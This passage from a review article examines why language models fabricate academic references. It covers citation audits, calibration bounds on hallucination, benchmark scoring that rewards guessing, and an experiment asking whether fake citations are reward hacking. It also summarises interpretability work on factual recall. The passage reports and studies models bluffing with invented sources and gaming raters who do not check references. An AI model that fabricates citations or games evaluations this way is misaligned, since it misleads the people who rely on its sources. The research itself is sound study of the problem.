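score = 60 × title overlap + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement.

A reference needed 80 points to count as real. One with a real title, the right year and entirely wrong authors scores exactly 80 and passes. One with the right authors and year but without the paper's long subtitle might have a title overlap of 0.6, which gives it 76 points, so it counts as hallucinated. In a sample of 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, 71 were real. Lowering the threshold to 65 cuts the hallucination rate of Claude Haiku 4.5 from 56.8% to 22.8%, but that of GPT-5-mini only from 11.4% to 9.3%, so much of the apparent gap between the two models is due to the threshold.

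Language models also make errors when they are used to check references. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* describes a test of several checkers. On references prepared for the test, GPT-5.2 caught about 91% of the fakes and flagged no real ones. On references from actual papers, it caught 78% of 467 fakes but also flagged 1,380 of 2,889 real ones, so about four in five of its flags were mistaken.

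### Authors, years and identifiers

Chen and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on which fields of a reference models get wrong. They asked nine open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, for lists of 5, 10 or 15 references on 50 computer-science topics. They also varied the citation style, and collected about 12,000 references per model. The table shows how often four of the models got each field right in lists of 15.

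| Model | Authors | Venue | Title | Year | DOI | Whole reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.1% | 38.6% | 40.2% | 40.6% | 53.5% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 9.1% | 25.9% | 34.4% | 33.8% | 20.2% | 3.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct | 8.2% | 25.5% | 34.1% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-14B | 3.4% | 12.5% | 10.9% | 21.5% | 6.4% | 0.4% |

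All nine models did worst on authors. Chen and colleagues take the ranking of the fields to reflect how models store bibliographic knowledge, but an author list is also longer than a year. If a model got each name right 60% of the time, independently of the others, it would get a whole list of four right 0.6⁴ = 13% of the time, which is the figure for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Chen and colleagues also don't say how they scored a list that gave the first names correctly but left out the rest.

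Topaz and colleagues partly addressed this problem by accepting any author list whose names were correct and in the right order up to the point where the model stopped, so ending with "et al." did not count as an error. Among references to real papers with a working identifier, 48.3% still had the wrong authors, while only 4.2% had the wrong year. Usually the first author was right and the co-authors were invented.

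Length may explain some of that too, but another possible cause is that people often refer to a paper as "Smith et al.", so the first author's name appears in many places where the others do not. Gist can't explain the difference, because the meaning of a paper no more implies its first author's surname than its third author's.

Chen and colleagues' percentages for correct years cover all references, including invented papers, which have no correct year. The 40.6% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct therefore depends largely on how many of its papers exist. In Topaz and colleagues' figures, which cover only real papers, a model's errors tend to occur together. The model got the year right 95.8% of the time and the journal 97.1% when it supplied a working identifier, but only 65.0% and 67.7% when it did not.

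The DOI result for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fits an account based on gist least well, because this model got DOIs right more often than titles. The other eight models got between 6.4% and 29.8% of DOIs right in lists of 15.

The scoring may have produced some of this. When a reference included a DOI, Chen and colleagues looked it up first and compared the other fields with the record they found. If a model gave a famous paper's real title and authors but a DOI that was one digit off and belonged to something else, the title and authors would not match that record, and the DOI could count as right because it leads somewhere. One model in Topaz and colleagues' audit made a similar mismatch, giving the exact title of a heart study with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. A guessed arXiv DOI can also lead to a real paper by luck, because it is a fixed prefix plus the preprint's serial number,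 and many plausible numbers belong to some paper. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini recheck doubtful references using web search, and two experts agreed with 93% of a sample of 200 final labels, so the pipeline must have caught many of these cases. But Chen and colleagues don't state whether they counted a missing DOI as wrong or left it out.

Even so, models do retain many identifiers. In Topaz and colleagues' audit, 10,529 answers named a real paper, and 72% of those had at least one identifier that led to that paper. The prediction that exact details fail more often than meaningful ones therefore holds only in part. Co-authors fail very often, but identifiers for papers the model knows fail less often than expected. One possible reason is that a DOI looks the same wherever it appears, whereas author lists vary in length and in how they abbreviate names. If so, retention depends on how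 often the identical string appeared in the training data. People remember papers differently, since hardly anyone learns a DOI by reading it in bibliographies.

### Position in the list and citation style

Chen and colleagues found that the first two references in a list were the most reliable. The error rate rose sharply at the third and then stayed about level. Longer lists were also less accurate overall. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the share of correct titles fell from 57.1% in lists of 5 to 32.5% in lists of 15, while for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct it fell only from 45.8% to 40.2%. The researchers suggest that models use up their most reliable memories early. That is plausible if a model begins with the best-known papers, but an early error could also make later ones more likely, since each reference becomes part of the input for the next. Asking for one paper at a time would help separate the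 two explanations.

The eight citation styles, which included APA, Chicago and IEEE, made almost no difference. The styles differed by less than four percentage points on every field, and none of the differences were statistically significant. But the models had to fill in the same five labelled fields of a structured data format whatever the style, so they may have written nearly the same thing each time. Style may still matter when a model writes an ordinary bibliography.

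### Well-known works and familiar topics

If repetition strengthens memory for exact wording, models should reproduce references to famous papers more accurately than references to obscure ones. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) tested this with GPT-4.1, using a paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often its reference appeared in the training data. The model gave five references to recent papers on each of 20 computer-science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely right, 68 named a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched no real paper.

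Among the real papers, the similarity between the generated and the true reference rose with the logarithm of the citation count (r = 0.75). Niimi puts the middle of the transition from reconstruction to recall at about 90 citations and describes near-verbatim recall above 1,248. Titles and first authors became more accurate even at fairly low citation counts, but accuracy for co-authors and journals stayed near zero until about 1,000 citations.

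The thresholds are approximate. The upper one is the lowest citation count in a cluster of nearly perfect references, but GPT-4.1 made errors in its references to some papers with far more citations. For example, it gave the wrong year, venue and pages for the paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation, which has over 12,000 citations. The citation counts also date from October 2025, more than a year after the model's training data ends.

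The year was the only field whose accuracy was unrelated to citation count. Niimi concludes that, except for a few landmark papers, the model rarely recalls a paper's year and usually estimates it from when the topic was active. A simpler explanation is that the model may have copied the year from the prompt, which asked for recent papers and contained a sample entry dated 2023. All four of the erroneous references that the paper analyses in detail are dated 2023.

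Models also tend to name famous papers. Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, gave GPT-4o the title, abstract and publication details of 10,000 papers and asked it for as many references as each paper had. About 43% of the roughly 275,000 references existed. Of those that existed, about 90% were among the top 10% most cited in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%. Unlike Niimi's correlation, which measures how accurately a model reproduces papers' references, these figures measure which papers it names.

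Topic familiarity has a similar effect. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write literature reviews on mental disorders. It fabricated 6% of its references on major depression, but 28 to 29% on lesser-known conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. In Chen and colleagues' data, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got almost no titles right on some topics and over 90% of them right on others.

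Together these findings support the third prediction fairly well, but they are all correlational. Famous papers differ from obscure ones in other ways, such as being older, and none of the studies counted how often a reference appeared in the training text.

### Titles that fit the topic

Algaba and colleagues also compared the meaning of each generated title with that of the paper it was meant to be cited in. Both real and invented titles were much closer to that paper than references taken from another paper in the same field. The invented titles were slightly closer than the real ones, presumably because a model can make up a title to fit the request but can't change what a real paper is about.

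Only 8.8% of the real references appeared in the paper's own bibliography, so GPT-4o was not simply reproducing that bibliography from memory. The pattern of citations among the real references, including how tightly they clustered, resembled that in human reference lists and differed from that in randomly shuffled lists from the same field. GPT-4o is evidently good at choosing papers that belong together. The first prediction is therefore correct, though it was the easiest to satisfy.

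### Real parts in false references

Some false references closely resemble the conjunction errors of the students who studied *zibtav* and *nukmep* and accepted *zibmep*. When Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for papers on a method of analysing customers, it offered a nonexistent article, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others. Chitturi and Raghunathan did co-author a different paper, though the model got both their initials wrong. The title of a real article by Fader, Hardie and Lee begins with "RFM and CLV", and the journal the model named is also real.

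In another case the model credited Ian Goodfellow and colleagues with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". The first half is the title of their famous paper. The second half is the subtitle of a well-known survey of representation learning that Yoshua Bengio, one of Goodfellow's co-authors, wrote with two others. Niimi compares such cases to a Hopfield network, a simple model of associative memory in which similar stored patterns can merge into a blend that matches none of them, but acknowledges that this analogy doesn't establish the mechanism.

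Larger samples come from references that people left in their own papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked whether the author names in references to non-existent works matched real researchers. These names were 22.2% less likely to match than those in genuine references, so some are probably invented along with the titles. The real researchers credited with non-existent works had 68.8% more publications than those in comparable genuine references.

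That fits the idea that names with many associations are easier to attach to the wrong work, but it also fits the simpler idea that a model writes common names more often. These references were also the ones left after any checks by human authors, who may be less likely to check a reference with a famous name.

The fourth prediction was that models would join a real author to someone else's real title more often than to an invented one. None of these audits makes that comparison. Zhao and colleagues studied only titles that don't exist. Topaz and colleagues found many real titles with wrong co-authors, but did not check whether those co-authors were real researchers in the field. The examples show that recombination happens, but how often it happens compared with plain invention is unknown.

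### False references in published papers

Zhao and colleagues searched databases for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some genuine references fail to match because of typing errors or database gaps, so the researchers took the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed the later excess to language models. By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv, 0.27% in a sample from PubMed Central, and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers mainly the social sciences and law. They estimate 146,932 excess unmatched references in these collections for 2025. The method estimates a total but does not identify which references are fabricated.

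Xu and colleagues found invalid references, confirmed by hand, in 1.07% of 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security. The share averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), a comparison of citation checkers, the company GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025.

People can produce and spread false references without a model. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a paper called AugMix in 16 different papers, and traced it to the "cite" button of OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers. Copying also makes later audits harder. Zhao and colleagues accepted a doubtful reference if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title, so a fabrication that enough people had copied would pass their test. They also found that Google Scholar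 contains a growing number of entries for works that do not exist.

Models could in principle learn fabricated references from published papers and repeat them. Topaz and colleagues tested this with the 50 passages that had contained a fabricated reference in print. When the models invented a reference, it was generally a new one. Their answers had little in common with the published fabrications, and almost none used the same identifier.

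### Recall and guessing can produce the same reference

When a model gives the right title and first author but three wrong co-authors, it may have retained part of the reference and filled in the rest. If the title is short and generic, though, the model could also have composed it from the topic and matched a real paper by chance. Algaba and colleagues found that the real works GPT-4o named had shorter titles and fewer authors than the references in human lists. That finding is consistent with both explanations, because short references are easier to remember and to guess.

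Near misses are just as ambiguous. Of the references that scored below 80 points in Naser's audit, 31% scored between 50 and 64, and Naser treats these as corrupted versions of real titles. But an invented title can reach that range without any memory of a particular paper. If it shares 40% of its words with an existing title, and the year and the author's common surname happen to match, it gets 24 points for the title and 20 for each of the other two, or 64 in total. Such a coincidence isn't remarkable when there are many millions of papers to compare it to. To show that models distort real references, one would need to know how closely entirely made-up titles match real ones by chance.

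A reference is more likely to be real if the model gives it again when the request is repeated. In Naser's audit, 28.6% of the references that a model produced in only one of three runs were real, compared with 88.9% of those it produced at least twice. Of the works that at least three different models named, 95.6% were real. This pattern would be expected if models recall real works and make up false ones afresh each time. But a model can also have strong habits, such as giving a popular surname for a certain topic, and these recur as reliably as memories. An audit records only the finished reference, so to tell habit from memory, researchers have to control what a model learns in training or examine its hidden states as it writes the name.

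## Why models guess: statistical theory and experiments on prompts and training

A language model that cannot recall a reference can say so, as a person can, but the 26 models that Topaz and colleagues audited declined fewer than 2% of requests. Gist and familiarity may explain what a model writes when its memory fails, but they don't explain why it answers instead of declining. According to a rival account, models invent references because training and prompts favour answering.

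### A lower bound for base models

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a base model can be forced to generate falsehoods by being good at its job, even if every document in its training data is true. The job is predicting text, and their measure of success is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance. A language model is calibrated, in their sense, if for every probability z

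E[p(y) | g(y) = z] = z,

where g(y) is the probability that the model generates statement y, and p(y) is the probability of y in the kind of text that the training data came from. Statements that the model generates one time in a million should, on average, turn up one time in a million in real text. The definition applies to statements rather than tokens, so two wordings of the same fact count as one.

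The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a certain person had for lunch last Tuesday. It depends on the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training documents, n. This share, written MF, is a standard estimate of how much of the next batch of text would consist of facts not yet seen. With probability at least 1 − δ,

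hallucination rate ≥ MF − Mis − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

Mis is the model's distance from perfect calibration, and e^s is the minimum number of plausible false statements for each true one.

Suppose a million documents contain one fact each, and 200,000 of those facts appear in only one document. MF is then 0.2. If there are a million plausible falsehoods per truth and δ is 0.01, the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.0062. A perfectly calibrated model must therefore generate falsehoods at least 19.3% of the time. If the model's miscalibration is 0.1, the minimum falls to 9.3%, and at 0.2 the theorem no longer gives a positive minimum.

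About 20% of new text from the same source would state facts that the training data lacks. A model that only repeated its training facts would assign them all of its probability, although they make up only 80% of the text, so it would be miscalibrated by 0.2. To be calibrated, it has to assign about a fifth of its probability to statements that aren't in its training data. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are vastly more numerous, so nearly all the new statements it generates are false.

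That argument assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that without the assumption about frequency, the error term grows with the size of the training data. In the example, the term would be 300 instead of 0.0003, and the bound would be uninformative.

### Why references should be an exception

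Kalai and Vempala don't think their theorem accounts for fabricated references. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on institutional web pages and in several indexes, so few papers, apart from very recent ones, would appear only once in the training data. If 1% did, the bound could be no higher than 1%. They conclude that there is "no inherent statistical necessity to hallucinate reference titles" and suggest limited capacity as another possible cause. A model may have many more parameters than there are articles, but those parameters must also encode everything else it has learned.

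The audits fit that suggestion. Niimi found near-verbatim recall in GPT-4.1 only for papers with more than about a thousand citations, so seeing a reference more than once in training is far from enough. The bound may be more relevant to the link between a claim and its source, since a particular sentence may be paired with a particular paper only once. But a model that failed to learn that link would cite the wrong real paper rather than invent one.

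The theorem also applies only to calibrated models, and post-training can undo calibration. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give an extreme case, a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It never hallucinates but is badly calibrated as a predictor of text.

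The theorem allows for a model's internals to reveal when it is guessing. Kalai and Vempala note that even an ideal model would generate falsehoods if its goal were to predict text. A model might be unable to tell which of 365 dates is someone's birthday, but its hidden states could still differ clearly between guessing a date and recalling one.

### Scores that make guessing pay

If post-training can teach a model to decline, something else must explain why models still invent answers. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined worked this way. The tenth used a graded scale, on which "I don't know" could still score below an answer rated fair despite containing falsehoods.

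If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points, and "I don't know" scores zero, then a guess with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L. For a model with a 5% chance of being right, that is 0.05 − 0.95L.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of a 5% guess | Guessing pays if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.90 | 50% |
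| 3 | −2.80 | 75% |
| 9 | −8.50 | 90% |

If a benchmark doesn't penalize wrong answers, guessing never scores worse than declining to answer, however little the model knows. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for errors, so that a guess breaks even when its probability of being correct is t.

Changing the scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the research, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks slightly higher. If each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini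 scores −4.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later tested, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, whether models answer differently when told how they will be scored. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with the value of declining written into each prompt. The models declined more often as that value rose, but they still answered too often. At the equivalent of a 3-point or 9-point penalty for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

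The argument is harder to apply to citations. A guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, but an invented title with four authors and a DOI has almost no chance. Even on a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers, inventing a reference improves a model's score only if the grader doesn't look it up.

### Asking for citations

Reward hacking is when a model scores well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Post-training often relies on people's ratings of answers, or on a second model trained to predict those ratings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues, without testing the claim, that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so this training rewards the appearance of certainty. A rater who doesn't check a reference would have no reason to mark down a fabricated one.

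Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, did run a test, and registered the predictions publicly before querying any model. The 900 questions cover US federal case law, science and medicine, with equal numbers in three groups:

- **Well known:** the question concerns a work that exists and is widely cited.
- **Obscure but real:** the work exists but has only 2 to 49 citations.
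- **Unanswerable:** no such work exists, as far as searches of several databases could establish.

The main experiment tested 12 open models: the base models Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and OLMo 2 13B, and three successive post-trained versions of each. Every model answered every question under four prompts, producing 43,200 answers. An answer counted as fabricating if it contained at least one fabricated citation, and answers without citations counted as not fabricating. Naboulsi treated a real title paired with another paper's authors as fabricated, so the totals include some misattributed citations.

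When the prompt contained only the question, 39.5% of the post-trained models' answers included a fabricated citation. When it also asked for at least two academic citations, 68.9% did. Longer answers have more room for citations, so a control prompt asked for at least three thorough paragraphs without mentioning sources. With that prompt, the rate was 47.1%. Length can therefore explain only a small part of the increase.

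The same request lowered fabrication in the three base models from 15.8% to 2.5%. Base models seldom cite anything, and the drop came from their mostly ceasing to cite with this prompt, not from caution. In a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, which Naboulsi added later, fabrication rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, as it had in the post-trained models. Nobody has established why, but its developers may have included instructions and answers in its pretraining data, which would have taught it to comply with requests before any post-training.

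The effect of the prompt also depended on the question. These rates combine all 12 models.

| Question group | Question alone | Two citations requested | Long answer requested | Uncertainty welcomed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 16.2% | 44.9% | 13.8% | 11.4% |
| Obscure but real | 29.4% | 50.9% | 30.3% | 8.2% |
| Unanswerable | 55.0% | 60.8% | 68.1% | 13.9% |

The request for citations had its largest effect on questions about well-known works, where one might expect models to need to invent least. One possible reason is that a model that remembers the right paper still has to find a second, and may make it up. With the request, models cited 1.48 works per answer, up from 0.87. Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations in each answer, in an analysis that included the extra base model and two more post-trained ones. The odds ratio for the request's additional effect on post-trained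 models fell from 6.75 to 2.28, where 1 would mean no additional effect. The number of citations therefore accounts for much of the effect, partly because an answer with more citations has more chances to contain a false one.

The last column shows results for a prompt that told models to say so if they weren't certain a source existed. This instruction cut fabrication on unanswerable questions from 55.0% to 13.9%. Each model's weights were the same under every prompt, so what it retained from training cannot explain the drop.

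Naboulsi accepts that instruction-following could also explain these results, so they don't show that the models had learned to exploit a careless rater. Post-trained models follow instructions, and one told to cite sources it cannot check will fabricate some as a side effect. The control prompt rules out length as an explanation, but not instruction-following.

### What each stage of training adds

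Comparing the successive versions of each model provides a second test. Supervised fine-tuning trains a base model to imitate example answers. Preference optimisation then trains it on pairs of answers, one of which is marked as better. In the two Llama families, the final stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The table gives the share of answers with a fabricated citation and, in brackets, the share with any citation, both averaged over the four prompts.

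| Family | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 3.3% (5.3%) | 34.1% (54.9%) | 49.4% (76.1%) | 48.9% (76.3%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4% (21.3%) | 35.6% (61.5%) | 51.1% (79.8%) | 52.8% (80.3%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.0% (18.7%) | 28.5% (66.6%) | 40.7% (84.1%) | 40.7% (84.2%) |

In each family, at least 60% of the total rise was present after supervised fine-tuning. Reward hacking does not easily explain this, because no rater scores the model's answers at that stage. Imitating examples that answer confidently and cite sources would be enough to produce this part of the rise. Preference optimisation added another 12 to 16 points, which fits the reward-hacking account better, and the final stage added almost nothing.

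Dividing the first number in each cell by the bracketed one gives the share of citing answers that contained a fabrication. This share was about 62% for the OLMo base model and 64% for the final version. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it was 48% in both. Only the smaller Llama clearly got worse, from 44% to 66%. The comparison is rough, since post-trained answers contain more citations each and the few questions on which a base model cites something may be unusual. But it suggests that post-training mainly made these models cite more often, and changed the reliability of their citations much less.

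Naboulsi's registered prediction was, more specifically, that fabrication would rise most steeply for obscure works. A model can recall little about either an obscure or a non-existent work, so if inability were the whole explanation, it should treat the two alike. A model trained to look well sourced should be most likely to fabricate when a real source exists but it can't recall the details. The prediction failed. From one stage to the next, the odds of fabrication grew 1.09 times as fast for obscure works as for well-known ones (95% interval 0.98 to 1.21), which is statistically indistinguishable from equal growth. That test used 12 models and would have missed an effect of the expected size about a quarter of the time. A more sensitive test with 15 models gave a ratio of 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01), slightly opposite to the prediction.

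This counts against the idea that models fabricate selectively where it is most useful, but it is weaker evidence against reward hacking in general. A rater who never checks references would reward a false one as much on a well-known topic as on an obscure one, which would produce the broad rise Naboulsi found.

### A judge that counts citations

Naboulsi built a simple statistical judge to test what a careless rater would reward. The judge used only the number of citations in an answer, their format, and whether the author names and venues looked plausible, with no information on whether the cited works existed. Naboulsi trained it on 14,400 answers by the Llama-based models, then used it to compare 3,600 pairs of answers by OLMo 2 13B, each with one answer from the base model and one from the final version. It rated the final version's answer higher in 85.8% of pairs.

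Nearly all of that preference came from the number of citations. When both answers had the same number, the figure dropped to 51.6%, and most of those pairs were ties. Convincing names and formats made almost no difference. The experiment shows that a reward for citing more would favour the models that fabricate more. It doesn't show that any developer used such a reward, and the judge is much cruder than the systems developers train on human ratings. Settling the matter would take an experiment that changes the reward during training, for example by having the rater look up every reference for one copy of a model and none for another.

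### How reliable the rates are

Naboulsi first checked citations against bibliographic and legal databases, then had a language model search the web for those the databases had not confirmed. In a hand-checked sample of 150 citations, the combined procedure caught 78% of the fabricated ones, and 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated. Naboulsi labelled the sample alone, so the study does not measure how often another person would have disagreed with the labels.

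The automated judge's labeling also drifted during the work. It labeled 37% of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated, 49% of the next 7,500 and 50% of the rest, although the mix of citations hardly varied. Tests showed no sign that the drift affected some training stages more than others. The results were less consistent across tests for prompts, but the main test showed no clear difference. The absolute rates are therefore less trustworthy than the comparisons between stages and between prompts.

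Another correction had a larger effect. A hand check found that 8 of 20 citations that the databases had confirmed were fabricated, so Naboulsi had the judge re-examine 6,852 more. This correction raised the statistical model's estimate of the gap between the request for citations and the request for length from 13 points to 28. The direction of the gap is well supported, but its size is uncertain. The models tested were open ones with 8 to 72 billion parameters, and the closed models that most people use may respond differently.

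### Bluffing and misremembering

Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in written exams. These students have little confidence in their plausible answers but give them anyway because a blank scores nothing. By contrast, someone who falsely remembers *sleep* after studying *bed* and *dream* is sure of the memory. The bluffing and false-memory accounts of fabricated citations therefore conflict over whether anything in the model distinguishes an invented reference from a remembered one.

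The prompt experiments contain some evidence that models bluff. When the prompt welcomed uncertainty, fabrication fell by 29% for well-known works, 72% for obscure ones and 75% for unanswerable questions. If the prompt had simply made models cite less across the board, these reductions should have been similar. The larger reductions where models had little to recall suggest that they have some ability to tell what they know from what they don't, although they may have been reacting to unfamiliar wording in the questions.

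Other results look more like misremembering. Even when the prompt encouraged expressions of uncertainty, 13.9% of answers to unanswerable questions contained a fabricated citation. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested kept giving wrong answers when errors were heavily penalized. A model that was only bluffing would have stopped, so these models either overestimated their accuracy or did not adjust properly for the penalty.

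Incentives and reconstruction explain different steps in producing a false reference. A prompt that demands two citations puts a model in the position of someone in Koriat and Goldsmith's test who must answer every question, even when the only candidates are weak. The demand affects whether the model answers, but it doesn't determine what the weak candidates look like. Reconstruction from partial memory offers a reason why a false reference would have the right first author and the wrong co-authors, or join the halves of two real titles, whereas scoring rules do not.

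## How a model recalls a fact: evidence from interventions on its internals

When a model writes the right author after a title, some computation in its layers has to turn the title into a name. Researchers have traced much of this kind of computation by damaging, blocking or replacing hidden states and measuring how the answer changes. Their experiments use short facts, such as the city where a building stands, and often score only the first token of the answer. None traced a whole reference with its authors, venue, year and DOI, so applying the results to citations involves some extrapolation.

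### From a title to its author

In the prompt "The author of *Pride and Prejudice* is", researchers call the title the subject and "author of" the relation. Experiments on similar prompts suggest that a model finds the answer in three steps.

1. **Gathering the name.** In early layers, attention heads copy information from "Pride" and "and" to "Prejudice", the last token of the title. The hidden state there then represents the whole title.
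2. **Adding associations.** Feed-forward layers add what training has linked to that title, such as Austen, Darcy and England.
3. **Carrying the answer.** In later layers, attention heads at the final token, "is", draw the author out of the title's hidden state and raise the score of "Jane".

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, say that a model combines the tokens of a name in its first attention layer, drawing on earlier work by Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) among others. In their own small model, the last token of a name began to attend strongly to the earlier ones within a few hundred steps of training. A model needs this step because a name means more than its separate words. If it only added up each word's associations, learning about *War and Peace* and *Crime and Punishment* would lead it to name an author for *War and Punishment*,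 much as the students who had studied *zibtav* and *nukmep* accepted *zibmep*.

### Damaging a name and repairing it

The evidence for the role of feed-forward layers begins with Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times on each of 1,000 facts. In the normal run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the damaged run, they added random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. The third run repeated the damaged one, except that they put back a single hidden state from the normal run. The effect of that state is

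effect = P(Seattle | noise, one state restored) − P(Seattle | noise).

The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the hidden state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. Restoring only the feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only the attention outputs recovered 1.6.

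They also restored hidden states while holding the feed-forward outputs at that token to their damaged values. Restoring states from the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, which suggests that feed-forward layers further up had been using those states to look up the fact. Restoring states from higher layers still had an effect, presumably because the lookup had already happened.

If a feed-forward layer stores facts, one should be able to rewrite a fact there. Meng and colleagues treated one of the layer's weight matrices, W, as a memory that turns a key k (the pattern for a subject) into a value v (what the model recalls about it). To move the Space Needle to Paris, they looked for a new matrix Ŵ that disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible, subject to

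Ŵk\* = v\*,

where k\* is the key for the Space Needle and v\* is a value that makes the model answer "Paris". In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

The success of these edits is weaker evidence than it looks, because ordinary further training of a single layer reached 99.6%. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) also found that editing a layer can change a fact even when tracing locates that fact in other layers. A successful edit shows that a layer can supply a fact, but the model may normally get it from somewhere else.

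### What the hidden state for a name contains

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined about 1,200 correct answers from each of GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They took the hidden state at the subject's last token and converted it into words, as if it came from the final layer. For the American football player Joe Montana, the highest-scoring tokens in GPT-J included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, those in GPT-2 included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

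In later layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens also appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Setting the output of ten consecutive early feed-forward layers in GPT-2 to zero reduced that share by about 88%. Doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

To find out how the answer leaves this hidden state, Geva and colleagues blocked the final token's attention to other tokens, a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, which contains the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the final token before information about the subject. The order was the same whether the relation came before or after the subject.

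For 68% of the questions, the final answer was already the top token in the output of at least one of GPT-2's attention layers. In the subject's hidden state, that answer ranked about 1,000th on average, so the attention heads had selected it from many candidates. Feed-forward layers at the final token produced the answer for only 31% of the questions.

Attention heads may also store some of the facts. When an attention layer extracted the answer, a head's weights alone linked the subject to the answer in 30% of cases in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contribute more than feed-forward layers at the subject's last token. This matters for citations because Chen and colleagues studied the internals of a Qwen model. The order of the steps seems better supported than the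 claim that feed-forward layers store the facts.

### General and specific routes to an answer

*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) reports that the relation both directs the search and contributes to the answer itself. A model's final score for each token is approximately the sum of contributions from every attention head and feed-forward layer, so researchers can calculate how much each head adds to the score of each possible answer. The team did this mainly in Pythia-2.8b, an open model, and also separated the part of each head's contribution that came from the subject from the part that came from the relation.

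Some attention heads relied almost entirely on the subject and still promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan when the prompt asked for his country. Others relied on the relation and promoted many countries, almost regardless of the subject. Replacing the outputs of the strongest relation heads with outputs from other prompts did not reduce performance on average. A third group combined both kinds of contribution, and feed-forward layers promoted many answers of the right type. The correct answer usually scored highest because it was the only candidate supported by both the subject and the relation.

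An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. The model turns scores into probabilities with

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

where sᵢ is the total score of candidate i. Suppose there are only three candidates for the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, one of them its heroine.

| Candidate | Score from "author of" | Score from the title | Probability with both | Probability without the title's scores |
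|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Austen | 2.0 | 3.0 | 88% | 42% |
| Charles Dickens | 2.2 | 0 | 5% | 52% |
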